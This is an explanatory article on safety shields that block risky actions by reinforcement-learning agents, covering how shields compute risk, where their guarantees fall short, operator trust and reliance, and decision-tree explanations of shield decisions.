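# Explaining Safety Shields for AI Agents and the Effect on Human Trust

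## What a safety shield does and what trusting it would mean

A safety shield is a program that checks an AI agent's actions while the agent runs and blocks those that are too risky, either by withholding them from the agent or by replacing them with safer ones. Engineers compute the shield beforehand from a formal model of the agent's surroundings and a rule defining what must never happen. Shields belong to a wider class of safety filters, some of which correct unsafe actions without any formal proof that they work.

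Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) end *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in the November issue of *Communications of the ACM*, with open questions. They ask how to obtain a reliable model of the world, how to keep guarantees when the world changes, and how to make probabilistic guarantees meaningful. They also ask, "can we explain shields in ways that increase trust in human-AI interactions?"

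The question comes up because shields are hard to read. A shield is usually a large lookup table that lists the permitted actions for each state, and *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger et al., 2025) points out that such a table does not show why an action counts as safe or unsafe. The agent behind it is typically a neural network, which is no easier to read. The paper starts from the premise that trust requires both safety guarantees and an understanding of how the system behaves. That is plausible, but it is a claim about human psychology, so no proof about a shield can settle it. It is also not obvious that more trust is always better, since a shield can be wrong in several ways.

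Most work on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some of the actions it tries do harm, and penalties for harmful outcomes help but don't guarantee safety. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained an agent to cross slippery ground beside lava in a small grid world. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) had introduced shields as a remedy for this problem, borrowing the idea from earlier work on hardware and software controllers. Practice has lagged behind the theory, which Pranger and Könighofer attribute to the expertise that the formal models demand and the lack of tools that fit ordinary machine-learning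 software. The human operator who reads a shield's explanations is therefore probably still hypothetical in most of this literature.

### The model, the rule and the game

Könighofer and colleagues use a delivery drone as their running example. It flies over a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings, and a southwest wind can blow it off course. In one cell next to a building, the action "north" takes the drone one cell north with probability *p* and blows it northeast into the building with probability 1 − *p*. This is a Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action.

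The world model behind a shield can leave out everything that doesn't affect safety, such as the air temperature or the address on the package. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) built a shield for the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a character collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. They dropped the dots from the model and kept the positions, which reduced it from roughly 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹², still far too many for a person to read through.

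Engineers usually write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "at the next step". A safety rule in the strict sense requires that something bad never happens. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The water level must always stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and the inlet valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The rule does not cover the agent's own task, which here is to heat the water cheaply.

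For an absolute guarantee, engineers discard the probabilities and treat the environment as an opponent. The agent picks an action, the environment picks any outcome the model allows, and the agent loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. An algorithm solves this safety game by working backwards from the set of unsafe states. It repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can move into the set whatever the agent does, until the set stops growing. The remaining states are the winning region, and the shield permits exactly the actions that keep the agent inside it whatever the environment does.

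In the water tank example, up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and the outflow may be zero. An open valve must stay open for three seconds, so opening it can add 6 litres. Because the level must stay under 100 litres, the shield blocks opening the valve at any level above 93. A person watching the tank at 95 litres sees spare capacity, a closed valve and no sign of trouble. The level could reach the limit within three seconds of the valve opening, but only in the worst case, so a correct block can look like a mistake. Alshiekh and colleagues consider this planning ahead the real strength of the method, and compare it to a car that must slow down long before it reaches a cliff.

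A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the agent's chosen action, letting it through if it is safe and replacing it if it is not. The difference matters for explanation because a replacement is a visible event, in which the agent chooses one action and another is carried out. A pre-shield only shortens the list of options, so an onlooker may never learn that the agent would otherwise have chosen something else.

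The shield needs a rule for choosing the replacement action. Pranger and Könighofer let the user choose the rule, which could select a fixed action such as braking, the permitted action with the lowest risk, or the permitted action that the agent values most. In the basic construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the designers fix the replacement in advance and can pick any safe action. Their paper also describes a variant in which the agent ranks its actions and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

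### Risk and the threshold

Absolute guarantees are often out of reach. A drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that behaves erratically, and a shield that demanded zero risk might forbid it to take off. Jansen and colleagues therefore kept the probabilities in the model and let the shield tolerate a small risk. The current standard definition, which both the review and Pranger and Könighofer use, takes the risk of an action to be the average, over the possible next states, of the lowest risk achievable from each of them:

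risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × minrisk(s′, h − 1)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and s′ is a possible next state. P is the probability of reaching s′, and h is the horizon, the number of steps the computation looks ahead. The term minrisk is the probability of breaking the rule if the agent takes only the safest actions afterward. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most ε, a threshold that a person sets.

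In an invented example, an action leads with probability 0.9 to a state whose lowest achievable risk is 0.02, and with probability 0.1 to a state whose lowest achievable risk is 0.5. Its risk is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.018 + 0.05 = 0.068. The shield permits the action if the threshold ε is 0.075 and blocks it if ε is 0.05. The less likely outcome contributes nearly three quarters of the risk, so a useful explanation of the shield's decision would have to mention it.

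A backward computation like the earlier one gives the values of minrisk. With no steps left, the risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. With one step left, the risk of each state is that of its least risky action, and so on up to h steps. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps. Designers keep the horizon finite because, over an infinite run, even an event with a tiny chance at every step will eventually happen, so the shield would forbid almost everything. They may set the horizon to the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

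The threshold, ε, changes behaviour a good deal, and the mathematics does not determine which value is right. Könighofer and colleagues trained drones in a grid where the wind had a 5% chance of displacing them, with a horizon of 20 steps. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, the drone learned to fly between two buildings, a little further from the walls than an unshielded drone. With ε at zero, it flew all the way round them and earned less reward. The two shields that allowed some risk led to faster learning than either no shield or the zero-risk shield, but allowed more violations than the latter.

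When every available action exceeds the risk threshold, the shield usually permits only the least risky one. Its output then looks the same as it does in ordinary situations, with some actions permitted and others blocked, even though the permitted action also exceeds the threshold.

Some shields use a different test. The shield by Jansen and colleagues compares each action with the safest one available, and permits it if the parameter δ times its risk is no greater than the lowest available risk. If δ is 0.25 and the safest action has a risk of 0.01, the limit is 0.04, and the action from the invented case, at 0.068, fails. If the safest action has a risk of 0.05, the limit rises to 0.2 and the same action passes. "Too risky" can therefore mean riskier than a fixed limit or much riskier than the safest alternative, depending on the shield. An explanation that confuses the two may persuade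 an operator, but it is not faithful to what the shield computes.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A shield's guarantee is a theorem about the model. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, Könighofer and colleagues write, the shield will not protect against reaching it. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, if the environment does something the model rules out, the rest of the safety game counts as a win for the agent, because they reason that a shield only has to work in environments that fit its model. This convention is sensible for a proof, but a person standing next to the machine may still be in danger when the model is wrong.

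Part of the model may come from data. For Pac-Man, Jansen and colleagues estimated how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes and turning the counts into probabilities. They note that errors in such a model accumulate as the horizon grows, which is one reason they look only 10 steps ahead. Against one ghost in a small maze, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. But against three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and against four ghosts it was zero with or without the shield, because looking 10 steps ahead was not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. The shield may have been correct each time it blocked a move and still have missed danger more than 10 steps ahead.

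One way to handle uncertain estimates is to work with ranges. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields for models in which each transition probability is an interval. The pessimistic variant assumes the worst values in the intervals. This makes it robust against estimation errors, but it will also tend to block more actions that are safe.

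A shield also depends on perception, because it looks up whatever state it is given. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, a user-written translation function turns the agent's observations into states of the model. In a robot with a camera, a neural network does part of this translation, and it can misclassify what the camera records. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, study an aircraft that must use a camera to follow the centreline as it taxis along a runway. If the network gets the aircraft's position wrong, even a flawless shield will look up the wrong row of its table.

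To address this, they estimate, from labelled data, an interval for the probability of each kind of misreading. At runtime the shield tracks every belief about the aircraft's true position that fits the readings so far, and it permits an action only if it is admissible with a set probability under all of those beliefs. With high probability over the training data, *if* the true error rates lie inside the intervals, then each permitted action meets a stated safety bound over a finite horizon. Weather missing from the training images could push the true rates outside the intervals. Caution can also leave the agent with no permitted action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), which also tests a shield on aircraft taxiing, reports that the shield improved safety but that the system sometimes got stuck in this way.

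The last gap is the least intuitive, because it appears even when the model and the sensors are perfect. A standard probabilistic shield recalculates the risk at each step without counting the risks the agent has already taken. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this in their Example 4 with a chain of states. At each step the agent can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The chance of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 0.1, so an agent that takes B at most once complies. When the agent reaches the second state, whether the shield should permit B therefore depends on whether the agent took B in the first, which a standard shield doesn't take into account.

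Option 1 permits B, because the agent can choose A from then on and keep the remaining risk at 0.1. Option 2 permits B only if the agent did not take it in the first state. Option 3 forbids B. The authors adopt Option 1. They argue that Option 2 tends to be conservative and hard to compute, and that it counts past risks against the agent even when they caused no harm. Option 3 works in this small example but in general leads to situations where the shield forbids every action. They acknowledge that under Option 1 the agent may take B at every step and so break the rule. The chance of harm is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, more than three times the stated limit.

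Risks below the threshold build up in the same way. If ε is 0.1 and the agent takes an action with an 8% risk at each of four steps, the total risk of harm is 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28%. An operator who hears that "the shield keeps the risk under 10%" will very likely think this applies to the whole run. The limit applies to each step, and it assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, which an agent seeking reward may not do.

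*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both keep the overall risk within the limit for every agent and leave alone every agent that would have stayed within it anyway. In a simple example, an agent is equally likely to enter either of two rooms, each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on the overall risk is 0.5. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one room complies with the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both rooms exceeds it. When the agent chooses the fatal action in one room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the other. If the shield blocks the fatal action in either room, it interferes with agents that comply because they would choose it only there. If it permits the action in both rooms, it lets through agents that exceed the limit.

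Several designs give up some permissiveness in return for a real bound on the total:

- le Court and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add extra information to each state and obtain a strict guarantee, provided that the safety-relevant dynamics are known.
- *RECREG* (2026) gives each step its own risk budget and proves that the total stays within ε if the budgets together do and if the backup policy is safe enough from the start.
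- Heck and colleagues build shields that use the history of the run and grow more permissive as they process more of it.

With these designs, an explanation may have to cover more than the present situation. Suppose the risk budget is 0.04 for the first step and halves at each later step. The shield then permits an action with a risk of 0.03 at the first step but blocks the same action in the same state at the second, because the budget has fallen to 0.02. A shield of the kind Heck and colleagues describe may even block an action because of what the agent might have done in a situation that never arose.

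### What an operator may ask

An operator is a person who supervises the agent and who may, in some systems, overrule the shield. Rieder and colleagues imagine one who asks why a vehicle may not keep its speed when an obstacle stands four metres ahead, and they answer with decision trees that show which features of the situation led to the block. That is only one of the questions that such a person could reasonably put:

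- Why did the shield block this action? The answer lies in the risk computation: which next states are dangerous, how likely they are, and where the threshold sits. For a shield with an absolute guarantee, it is a sequence of moves by the environment that ends in a violation.
- Why did it choose this replacement? That depends on the fallback rule. If the designers simply fixed some safe action in advance, the honest answer is that any safe action would have done, and a story about why braking was best would be false.
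- Why does this rule apply? The computation takes the rule and the threshold as given, so the reasons have to come from the people who wrote them. In the water tank, the ban on opening the valve at 95 litres follows from two requirements together, one against overflow and one against wear. Without the three-second requirement, the shield could open the valve for one second and close it again. An operator who needs hot water now may want to know that the ban partly protects a valve.
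- What does the model assume? In one of the demonstrations in the review, the designers modelled a second drone as an attacker that actively tries to collide. An operator who knows that the other drone flies a fixed route will see why the shield keeps such a wide berth, and may disagree with it.
- What does the shield not cover? Here belong misreadings by the camera, events beyond the horizon, risks that add up over many steps, and harms that nobody wrote into the rule.

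An operator can use a lookup table to answer at most the question about the blocked action, and only with a verdict or a number. The table does not contain the assumptions or the gaps, which the operator would need to know to judge when the shield is likely to be wrong.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

The word "trust" here covers both an attitude and a behaviour. The attitude, *trust* proper, is a person's expectation that the system will serve them well under uncertainty, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. The behaviour is *reliance*, such as whether the person accepts or overrides the shield's decision. The two don't always match, since a person may distrust a shield but accept its decision for lack of time, or trust it in general but override a particular decision.

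*Appropriate reliance* means accepting a system's decision when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong decision is *over-reliance*, which many experiments on AI advice have studied. A shield's block is wrong, or needless, when the action's true risk was within the threshold but the shield computed a risk above it, for instance because the model overestimated the wind. If the threshold is 0.05, the shield is right to block an action with a risk of 0.068, even though that action would end well more than nine times in ten if safe actions followed it. An operator who overrides a block and comes to no harm has therefore learned very little about whether the block was needless.

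In a hypothetical example, a shield blocks 100 actions, 90 correctly and 10 needlessly. The operator decides whether to uphold or override each block, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right blocks upheld (of 90) | 70 | 88 |
| Right blocks overridden | 20 | 2 |
| Needless blocks overridden (of 10) | 6 | 1 |
| Needless blocks upheld | 4 | 9 |
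| Correct decisions (of 100) | 76 | 89 |

The explanations have worked on most measures: correct decisions rise from 76 to 89, upheld blocks rise from 74 to 97, and a questionnaire would quite likely show more trust. But the operator now catches only one needless block, down from six. Without explanations, they overrode 22% of the right blocks and 60% of the needless ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. With explanations, they override only 2% and 10%, so they uphold nearly every block. A person who upheld every block without reading anything would have made 90 correct decisions, one more than the operator with explanations.

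The gain in correct decisions also depends on how good the shield is. With the explanations, the operator upheld 20 percentage points more of the right blocks but caught 50 points fewer of the needless ones. The explanations therefore increase correct decisions overall only if more than about 71% of the blocks are right. If the operator behaved the same way with a poorer shield, half of whose blocks were needless, the explanations would reduce correct decisions from about 69 in 100 to about 54. Scores on a trust questionnaire could rise with either shield, even though decisions would get worse with the poorer one.

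The explanations can still be useful. Overriding a correct block may cause a crash, while upholding a needless one may cause a short delay, and someone who weighs the errors that way would accept five more delays in exchange for 18 fewer dangerous overrides. A guarantee that assumes the shield's decision is final also fails once an operator overrides a correct block, which is another reason to use explanations that discourage such overrides. But the effect is greater compliance, and it would be a mistake to report it as evidence that people understood when the shield errs. To distinguish compliance from understanding, an experiment has to include incorrect blocks and count how often people uphold or override them.

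The 100 decisions do not include the more dangerous error, which is permitting an action that the shield should have blocked. A needless block wastes time or reduces reward, but the operator can notice it. When the shield wrongly permits an action, it does not intervene, so a system that explains only its blocks gives no explanation, and nothing prompts the operator to look. The model may have marked a harmful state as harmless, the camera may have misread the scene, or the agent may be taking its fourth 8% risk in a row. If a run of clear and convincing explanations has persuaded the operator that the shield is reliable, they may also have stopped watching for its errors.

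## Decision trees that show why an action is blocked

*dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) describes a safe controller for a car's cruise control, which must never let the car hit the one in front. Stored as a lookup table, the controller has 300,000 lines and takes up 418 megabytes. Each line gives the speeds of both cars, the distance between them and the permitted actions. An operator who finds the right line learns whether the car may accelerate, but not which of the three numbers decided it or how much they would have to change for a different answer. Engineers can compress the table into a binary decision diagram, a graph of tests on the individual bits of each number. The diagram for the cruise control has 1,448 nodes, but it is still hard to interpret because people don't think about distance in binary digits.

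A decision tree consists of yes-or-no questions about quantities that people use, such as whether the distance is less than 5 metres. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the result. Questions and leaves are both called nodes.

A standard algorithm builds the tree from the table. If all the states have the same result, it makes a leaf. Otherwise it picks the question that splits the states into the two most uniform groups, and repeats the procedure on each group. One measure of uniformity is entropy, which is zero when everything in a group has the same result:

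entropy = −Σ p(u) log₂ p(u)

Here p(u) is the share of the group's states with result u. Suppose an obstacle can be any whole number of metres away from 1 to 8. Below 5 metres the shield permits only braking, and from 5 metres on it also permits keeping the speed. The eight states have an entropy of 1. Asking whether the distance is less than 5 metres splits them into two groups with entropy 0. The algorithm prefers this to asking whether the distance is less than 3 metres, which leaves a uniform group of two states and a mixed group of six with an entropy of 0.92.

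A decision tree that replaces a shield must agree with the shield's table in every state, because a wrong leaf might permit a fatal action. The algorithm therefore has to keep splitting until every leaf is uniform. By contrast, trees in machine learning usually misclassify some of their training cases, which helps them classify new ones.

### Why permissive shields make large trees

If a controller picks a single action in each state, its decision tree has at most as many different results as there are actions. A shield permits a set of actions, so its tree can have up to 2ⁿ different results for n actions. A car that can accelerate, brake, change lane to the left or right, or do nothing has 5 actions, which can form 32 sets. Two states in which braking is safe can share a leaf in the controller's tree, but they need separate leaves in the shield's tree if a lane change is also safe in only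 one of them.

Choosing one permitted action per state can make a tree much smaller. In *dtControl*, an earlier paper on the same software, Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020) studied a heating controller for a ten-room building with heaters in two rooms. Its table listed 52,488 pairs of states and permitted actions, and the exact tree had 8,648 questions. Cutting the table to one action per state before building the tree reduced this to 2,703 questions. Choosing the action while building the tree, so that as many states as possible could share it, reduced it to three. They could then easily see that the controller needed temperature sensors in only two of the ten rooms.

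The same method shrinks the exact tree for the cruise control from 987 nodes to 3. But the 3-node controller only slows the car to its minimum speed. The car will never hit the one in front, but the controller ignores the secondary goal of staying close to it. It would also be useless as a shield, because an agent that may only slow down has nothing left to learn.

Ashok and colleagues got a better result by deriving the tree's questions from the equations of motion, such as whether the car could still stop in time. Their tree has 11 nodes and permits everything the original table permits. Tree size therefore depends heavily on which questions the tree can use. In *Uppaal Coshy*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) report a similar effect for a bouncing ball that a player must hit often enough to keep it moving. They divided the ball's possible heights and speeds into a grid of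 1,430,000 cells and merged neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions, which left 2,972 regions. When they used the ball's mechanical energy instead of its height, a grid of 1,300 cells was enough, and merging reduced it to 79 regions. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) had already combined such changes of variables with decision trees, and the trees cut the size by a further one to two orders of magnitude.

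### Four classes of state and three trees

Rieder and colleagues presented a method at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, that keeps the shield fully permissive and splits the explanation into separate decision trees. The operator gets a small tree about the general situation, another about the available actions and, on request, a third kind that traces what a blocked action could lead to. The method needs the world model and the safety rule, which any shield already requires. Designers can also supply their own questions, called predicates.

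The software first computes the risk of every action in every state, as for any probabilistic shield. It then sorts the states by comparing these risks with the threshold ε:

- In a safe state, every action has a risk of at most ε.
- In a critical state, at least one action has a risk of at most ε and at least one has a higher risk.
- In a dangerous state, the agent has not yet broken the rule, but every action has a risk above ε.
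- In an unsafe state, the agent has already broken the rule.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the agent has three actions. If their risks are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the state is safe. If they are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.068, it is critical, and if they are 0.06, 0.2 and 0.4, it is dangerous. Raising ε to 0.07 makes the critical state safe and the dangerous one critical, although the risks have not changed. An operator who takes "safe" in its everyday sense could easily miss this.

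When the shield permits only one action, the action's class does show the operator whether it is acceptable or merely the least risky one available. The bare list of permitted actions looks the same in both cases.

The level 1 tree sorts states into the four classes. The software builds it before the agent starts work. The tree can be small mainly because its leaves can hold only four different results, however many actions the agent has.

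A level 2 tree covers only the states in one critical or dangerous leaf of the level 1 tree. Its leaves hold sets of actions, so the 2ⁿ problem applies here too, but the states already share the same answers to the level 1 questions, so the tree usually has fewer distinctions to make. It shows which actions the shield permits if the level 1 leaf is critical, and which action is least risky if that leaf is dangerous.

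Level 3 is an execution tree, which shows how a particular blocked action could lead to harm. The software assumes that the agent takes the blocked action now and the safest available action at every later step, so the outcome depends only on chance. It finds the most probable path from the present state to a violation of the rule, then the next most probable, and so on until their total probability exceeds ε. Standard algorithms for finding shortest routes can do this search if the negative logarithm of each step's probability is used as its distance. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the most probable path becomes the shortest. Finally, the software merges paths that begin in the same way into a tree.

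If the threshold ε is 0.05 and the three most likely paths to a collision have probabilities of 0.03, 0.015 and 0.01, the search stops after the third because the total, 0.055, exceeds ε. If ε is zero, one path is enough, since any chance of harm exceeds the threshold. The tree can become large when the threshold is higher and each path is improbable. For example, if ε is 0.075 and no path has a probability above 0.001, it takes at least 76 paths to exceed the threshold.

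### The car that may not keep its speed

In the paper's example, the shield blocks a vehicle at position 3 from keeping its speed when an object is 4 metres ahead, at position 7.

The level 1 tree places the state in the critical class because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. This tells the operator that some actions are too risky here and others are not. The level 2 tree for that leaf splits at 5 metres. Below that distance the shield permits only braking, and above it the shield would also let the vehicle keep its speed. The operator now has an answer to the original question and also knows when it would have been different, which the lookup table could not have shown.

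The execution tree explains the 5-metre figure by showing what happens if the vehicle keeps its speed. In the next step it reaches position 5, with the object still at 7. From there, even if it brakes, the distance falls to zero within two more steps. The operator can then see that the vehicle must begin braking now because braking later would not be enough. This kind of planning ahead makes correct blocks look like mistakes.

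The example is very simple, with one obstacle and one relevant quantity. It doesn't show speed, which must affect how much room the vehicle needs. Other settings require larger trees.

### Tests on ice, on a highway and on a runway

Frozen Lake is a standard test environment, a grid of slippery ice with holes in it. Each time the agent moves, it has a 5% chance of slipping in a different direction. Rieder and colleagues set ε to 0.075 and put no limit on the horizon, which works here presumably because a run ends when the agent reaches its goal. They supplied questions about the distance to the nearest hole, both overall and in each compass direction. In their published example, the shield forbids moving north from the tile (6, 7). The paths in the execution tree lead into a hole with a total probability of 0.08, just above the 0.075 limit. The level 2 tree for the dangerous tiles amounts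 to advice to go east if the nearest hole on that side is far enough away, and otherwise to head for the nearest safe tile.

To test how large the trees get, the researchers generated ten random lakes at each of ten sizes, from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 tiles, with holes on about 15% of the tiles. The trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shields' lookup tables. Even the single tree for the whole shield stayed small when holes covered 4% of the tiles. The trees grew when holes covered 20%, because tiles surrounded by several holes tend to be dangerous rather than critical, and the border between the two classes is harder to describe. The trees are therefore largest where there are many holes, which may well be where an operator needs them most.

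In the highway tests, the agent drives a car among slower vehicles and must keep a distance of 20 metres from them, with ε at zero. The road has two or three lanes, and the car's speed is either fixed or variable. In the taxiing tests, an aircraft must keep its heading within 20 degrees and stay close to the centreline. The paper gives the permitted deviation as 0.8 metres in one place and 80 decimetres (8 metres) in another. Steering works perfectly in one version, while in the other, slippery version, the aircraft has a 10% chance of turning twice as far as intended. The table gives the size of each shield as a lookup table and the number of nodes in each kind of tree. The second taxiing row is probably the slippery version.

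| Test | Lookup table | Single tree | Level 1 tree | Level 2 tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, 2 lanes, changeable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, changeable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

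The method works best on the largest case, where a single tree already reduces 232,216 entries to 555 nodes. The hierarchy reduces this to 57 nodes for level 1 and an average of 45.1 for level 2, so the two trees an operator would need have less than a fifth as many nodes as the single tree. The paper's appendix instead gives slightly below 70 and 36 nodes for the same case, which comes to about the same total.

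With three lanes and a fixed speed, the hierarchy barely helps. The single tree has 18 nodes and the level 1 tree has 17, and the operator still needs a level 2 tree to see which actions the shield permits. In three of the six cases, the level 1 tree and an average level 2 tree together have more nodes than the single tree. Most of the saving in those cases comes from using a tree rather than from the hierarchy. The hierarchy helps when the car can change its speed, which adds actions and makes the sets of permitted actions more varied.

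The shields and trees take little time to compute. On a laptop, the highway shields took between 0.1 and 50 seconds and the level 1 trees between 1.3 and 17.4 seconds. The main text gives the longest time for the three-lane road with fixed speed, but the appendix gives it for the version with changeable speed, which is more plausible for a tree of that size. For Frozen Lake, the shields took up to 15.4 seconds and the trees about 2 seconds each at every grid size. For taxiing, each shield took 0.19 seconds and each tree 1.5 seconds.

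The method computes the level 2 trees while the agent is running, which took up to 3.6 seconds on average in the largest highway case. At the speeds used in the two-lane version, 20 to 29 metres per second, a car would travel 72 to 104 metres in that time. An explanation that arrives so late can help an operator review a block but not decide whether to override it. Designers could probably avoid this delay by computing all the level 2 trees in advance, since each depends only on a leaf of the level 1 tree. Execution trees are harder to prepare in advance because each one belongs to a particular state and action.

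### What the trees are faithful to

The level 1 tree reproduces the shield's classification of every state exactly, including its mistakes. When Rieder and colleagues trained an agent on the three-lane highway with changeable speed, the car crashed a few times even though the shield was active and ε was zero. They attributed the crashes to a world model that was not completely accurate. They had already taken steps to make it accurate, such as recording the agent's previous action in each state, because the simulator uses that action to determine the car's speed. An operator who checked the trees when the agent chose the action that led to a crash would most likely have found it listed as permitted, which would have correctly described the shield's decision but not the actual danger.

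Shields built from simulations have a similar weakness. Brorholt and colleagues build a shield by simulating what can happen from sampled points in each cell, which may miss rare outcomes. They then convert the shield into an equivalent tree. They saw no unsafe runs in 10,000 and estimate with 99% confidence that the shields are at least 99.47% safe. These results are good evidence that the shields are safe, but converting them to trees does not strengthen that evidence.

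The explanation that the shield permits only braking "because" the distance is less than 5 metres holds for every state in the leaf, but the shield computed the probability of future violations and never compared the distance with 5 metres. The learning algorithm found afterwards that a cut at 5 metres separates the results. If it had been given a question about the time to collision instead, it might have produced a different reason for the same block. The tree correctly shows which actions are blocked, but the reason it gives is only one of several that fit. The execution tree is closer to the shield's actual computation, since it consists of the predicted events that made the risk too high.

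The execution tree therefore lets an operator question the model itself, an advantage the paper doesn't discuss at length. If the tree shows the vehicle ahead braking to a standstill for no reason, an operator who knows the road can object that this never happens. A sentence about distances doesn't give the operator that chance. Brorholt and colleagues, who don't produce explanations of this kind, write that an explanation of why the shield marks a state as unsafe would help them debug their models.

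The execution tree can also mislead, for three reasons. First, it stops as soon as the total probability passes the threshold, so it gives only a lower bound on the risk. Actions with risks of 0.08 and 0.6 may have very similar trees, though the difference would matter to an operator considering an override. Second, the tree contains only paths that end in harm. In the Frozen Lake example, these paths have a total probability of 0.08, and the tree omits the other 0.92, some of which may also end in harm. A person who sees every branch lead to a hole may well overestimate the danger. Third, the paths assume the safest actions after the blocked one, so they do not predict what this particular agent would have done.

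### Small trees and readable trees

The compact trees depend on good predicates, which people have to supply. On the three-lane highway with changeable speed, much of the level 1 tree covers special cases in which the car can move into the rightmost lane and brake before it reaches the vehicle there, or switch back to the middle lane. Rieder and colleagues write that a predicate for these cases would shrink the tree drastically but require more detailed knowledge of driving. They hope to generate predicates automatically in future.

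Automation could make the trees smaller but harder to read. Ashok and colleagues give the example of a program that numbers colours as red = 0, blue = 1 and green = 2. A tree may then contain the question "is the colour at most 2?", which the program can evaluate but a human reader can't make sense of. Questions about weighted sums of several quantities can also replace many simple ones, but Ashok and colleagues point out that automatically chosen weights can make the tree harder to explain.

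Even questions written by people can be obscure. For the two-lane highway, Rieder and colleagues define a variable for the distance to the next vehicle in the car's own lane. They set it to 100 when the car is in the left lane, which has no other traffic. The level 2 tree for the fixed-speed version uses this variable to decide whether the car may change lanes. The tree has only three nodes, the fewest a tree with a question can have, but it appears to forbid a lane change because the road ahead is clear, unless the operator knows that a large distance means the car is in the left lane.

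The paper measures explainability by the number of nodes, and the example shows one reason to be cautious about this measure. Another is that an operator who wants to understand one block follows only a single path from the top of the tree to a leaf. If the trees in the largest highway case were perfectly balanced, a path through the single tree of 555 nodes would contain about eight questions. A path through the level 1 tree would contain about five, and one through an average level 2 tree would add between four and five more. The hierarchy would then save the operator no questions on a single block. Real trees are rarely balanced, so the true figures will differ, and the hierarchy also lets the operator stop after level 1. Total size matters more for someone who wants an overview of the shield before the agent starts work, and for that purpose 57 nodes are a clear improvement on 555.

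On the two-lane road with changeable speed, the trees average 33 nodes, but one has 81 and the others are much smaller. How much this matters depends on how often the car gets into the situations that the large tree covers. A trained agent visits only a small part of the state space, and Rieder and colleagues plan to focus future explanations on the states it visits frequently. This seems sensible for everyday use, although the rare states may be where an operator most needs help.

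The best evidence that small trees improve anyone's understanding comes from engineers looking at their own systems. When Ashok and colleagues reduced the cruise control to a tree with a handful of nodes in 2020, they noticed that the car slowed down when the vehicle in front was far away. This made no sense and led them to a mistake in the model. The example is encouraging, partly because the explanation lowered their confidence in the controller for a good reason, but it is an anecdote about experts who had time to think and knew how the system should behave. Rieder and colleagues tested their method without human participants and name a user study as future work. They showed that the trees are small and agree with the shield. It is still unknown whether operators understand the trees, trust the shield more or make better decisions about overriding it.

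### Giving up permissiveness for simplicity

In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Graz University of Technology), Cano Córdoba (2025) calls the shield "a sort of black box" from the user's perspective and suggests two remedies for future work, without testing either. A language model could explain each decision in terms of what the environment might do next, or designers could condense the shield into something like a decision tree, "maybe trading minimality of intervention for a more understandable shield".

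Unlike the approach of Rieder and colleagues, the second idea makes the shield interfere more often than necessary. Suppose an exact shield lets a car keep its speed from a distance of 5 metres when it is driving slowly and from 9 metres when it is driving fast. A simplified shield could require 9 metres in every case. Any operator can remember that rule and predict what the shield will do, but the shield now interferes with a slow car between 5 and 9 metres, where the risk is within the threshold.

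Level 3 explanations would then fail for some blocks. If ε is 0.05 and the simplified shield blocks an action with a risk of 0.03, the probabilities of the paths to harm can't add up to more than 0.03, so the search can't find enough evidence to justify the block. The shield would have blocked the action because the designers wanted a simple rule. An operator who knows this has a fair reason to override the block, and designers would have to decide whether to allow that.

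Simplification can also affect the guarantee. If the shield allows no risk, every permitted action keeps the agent inside the winning region, so designers can remove any permitted actions as long as one remains in each state. A shield with a positive risk threshold computes each action's risk on the assumption that the safest actions will follow. If simplification removes one of those safest actions, the agent can no longer achieve the computed risk, and the designers have to calculate the risks again.

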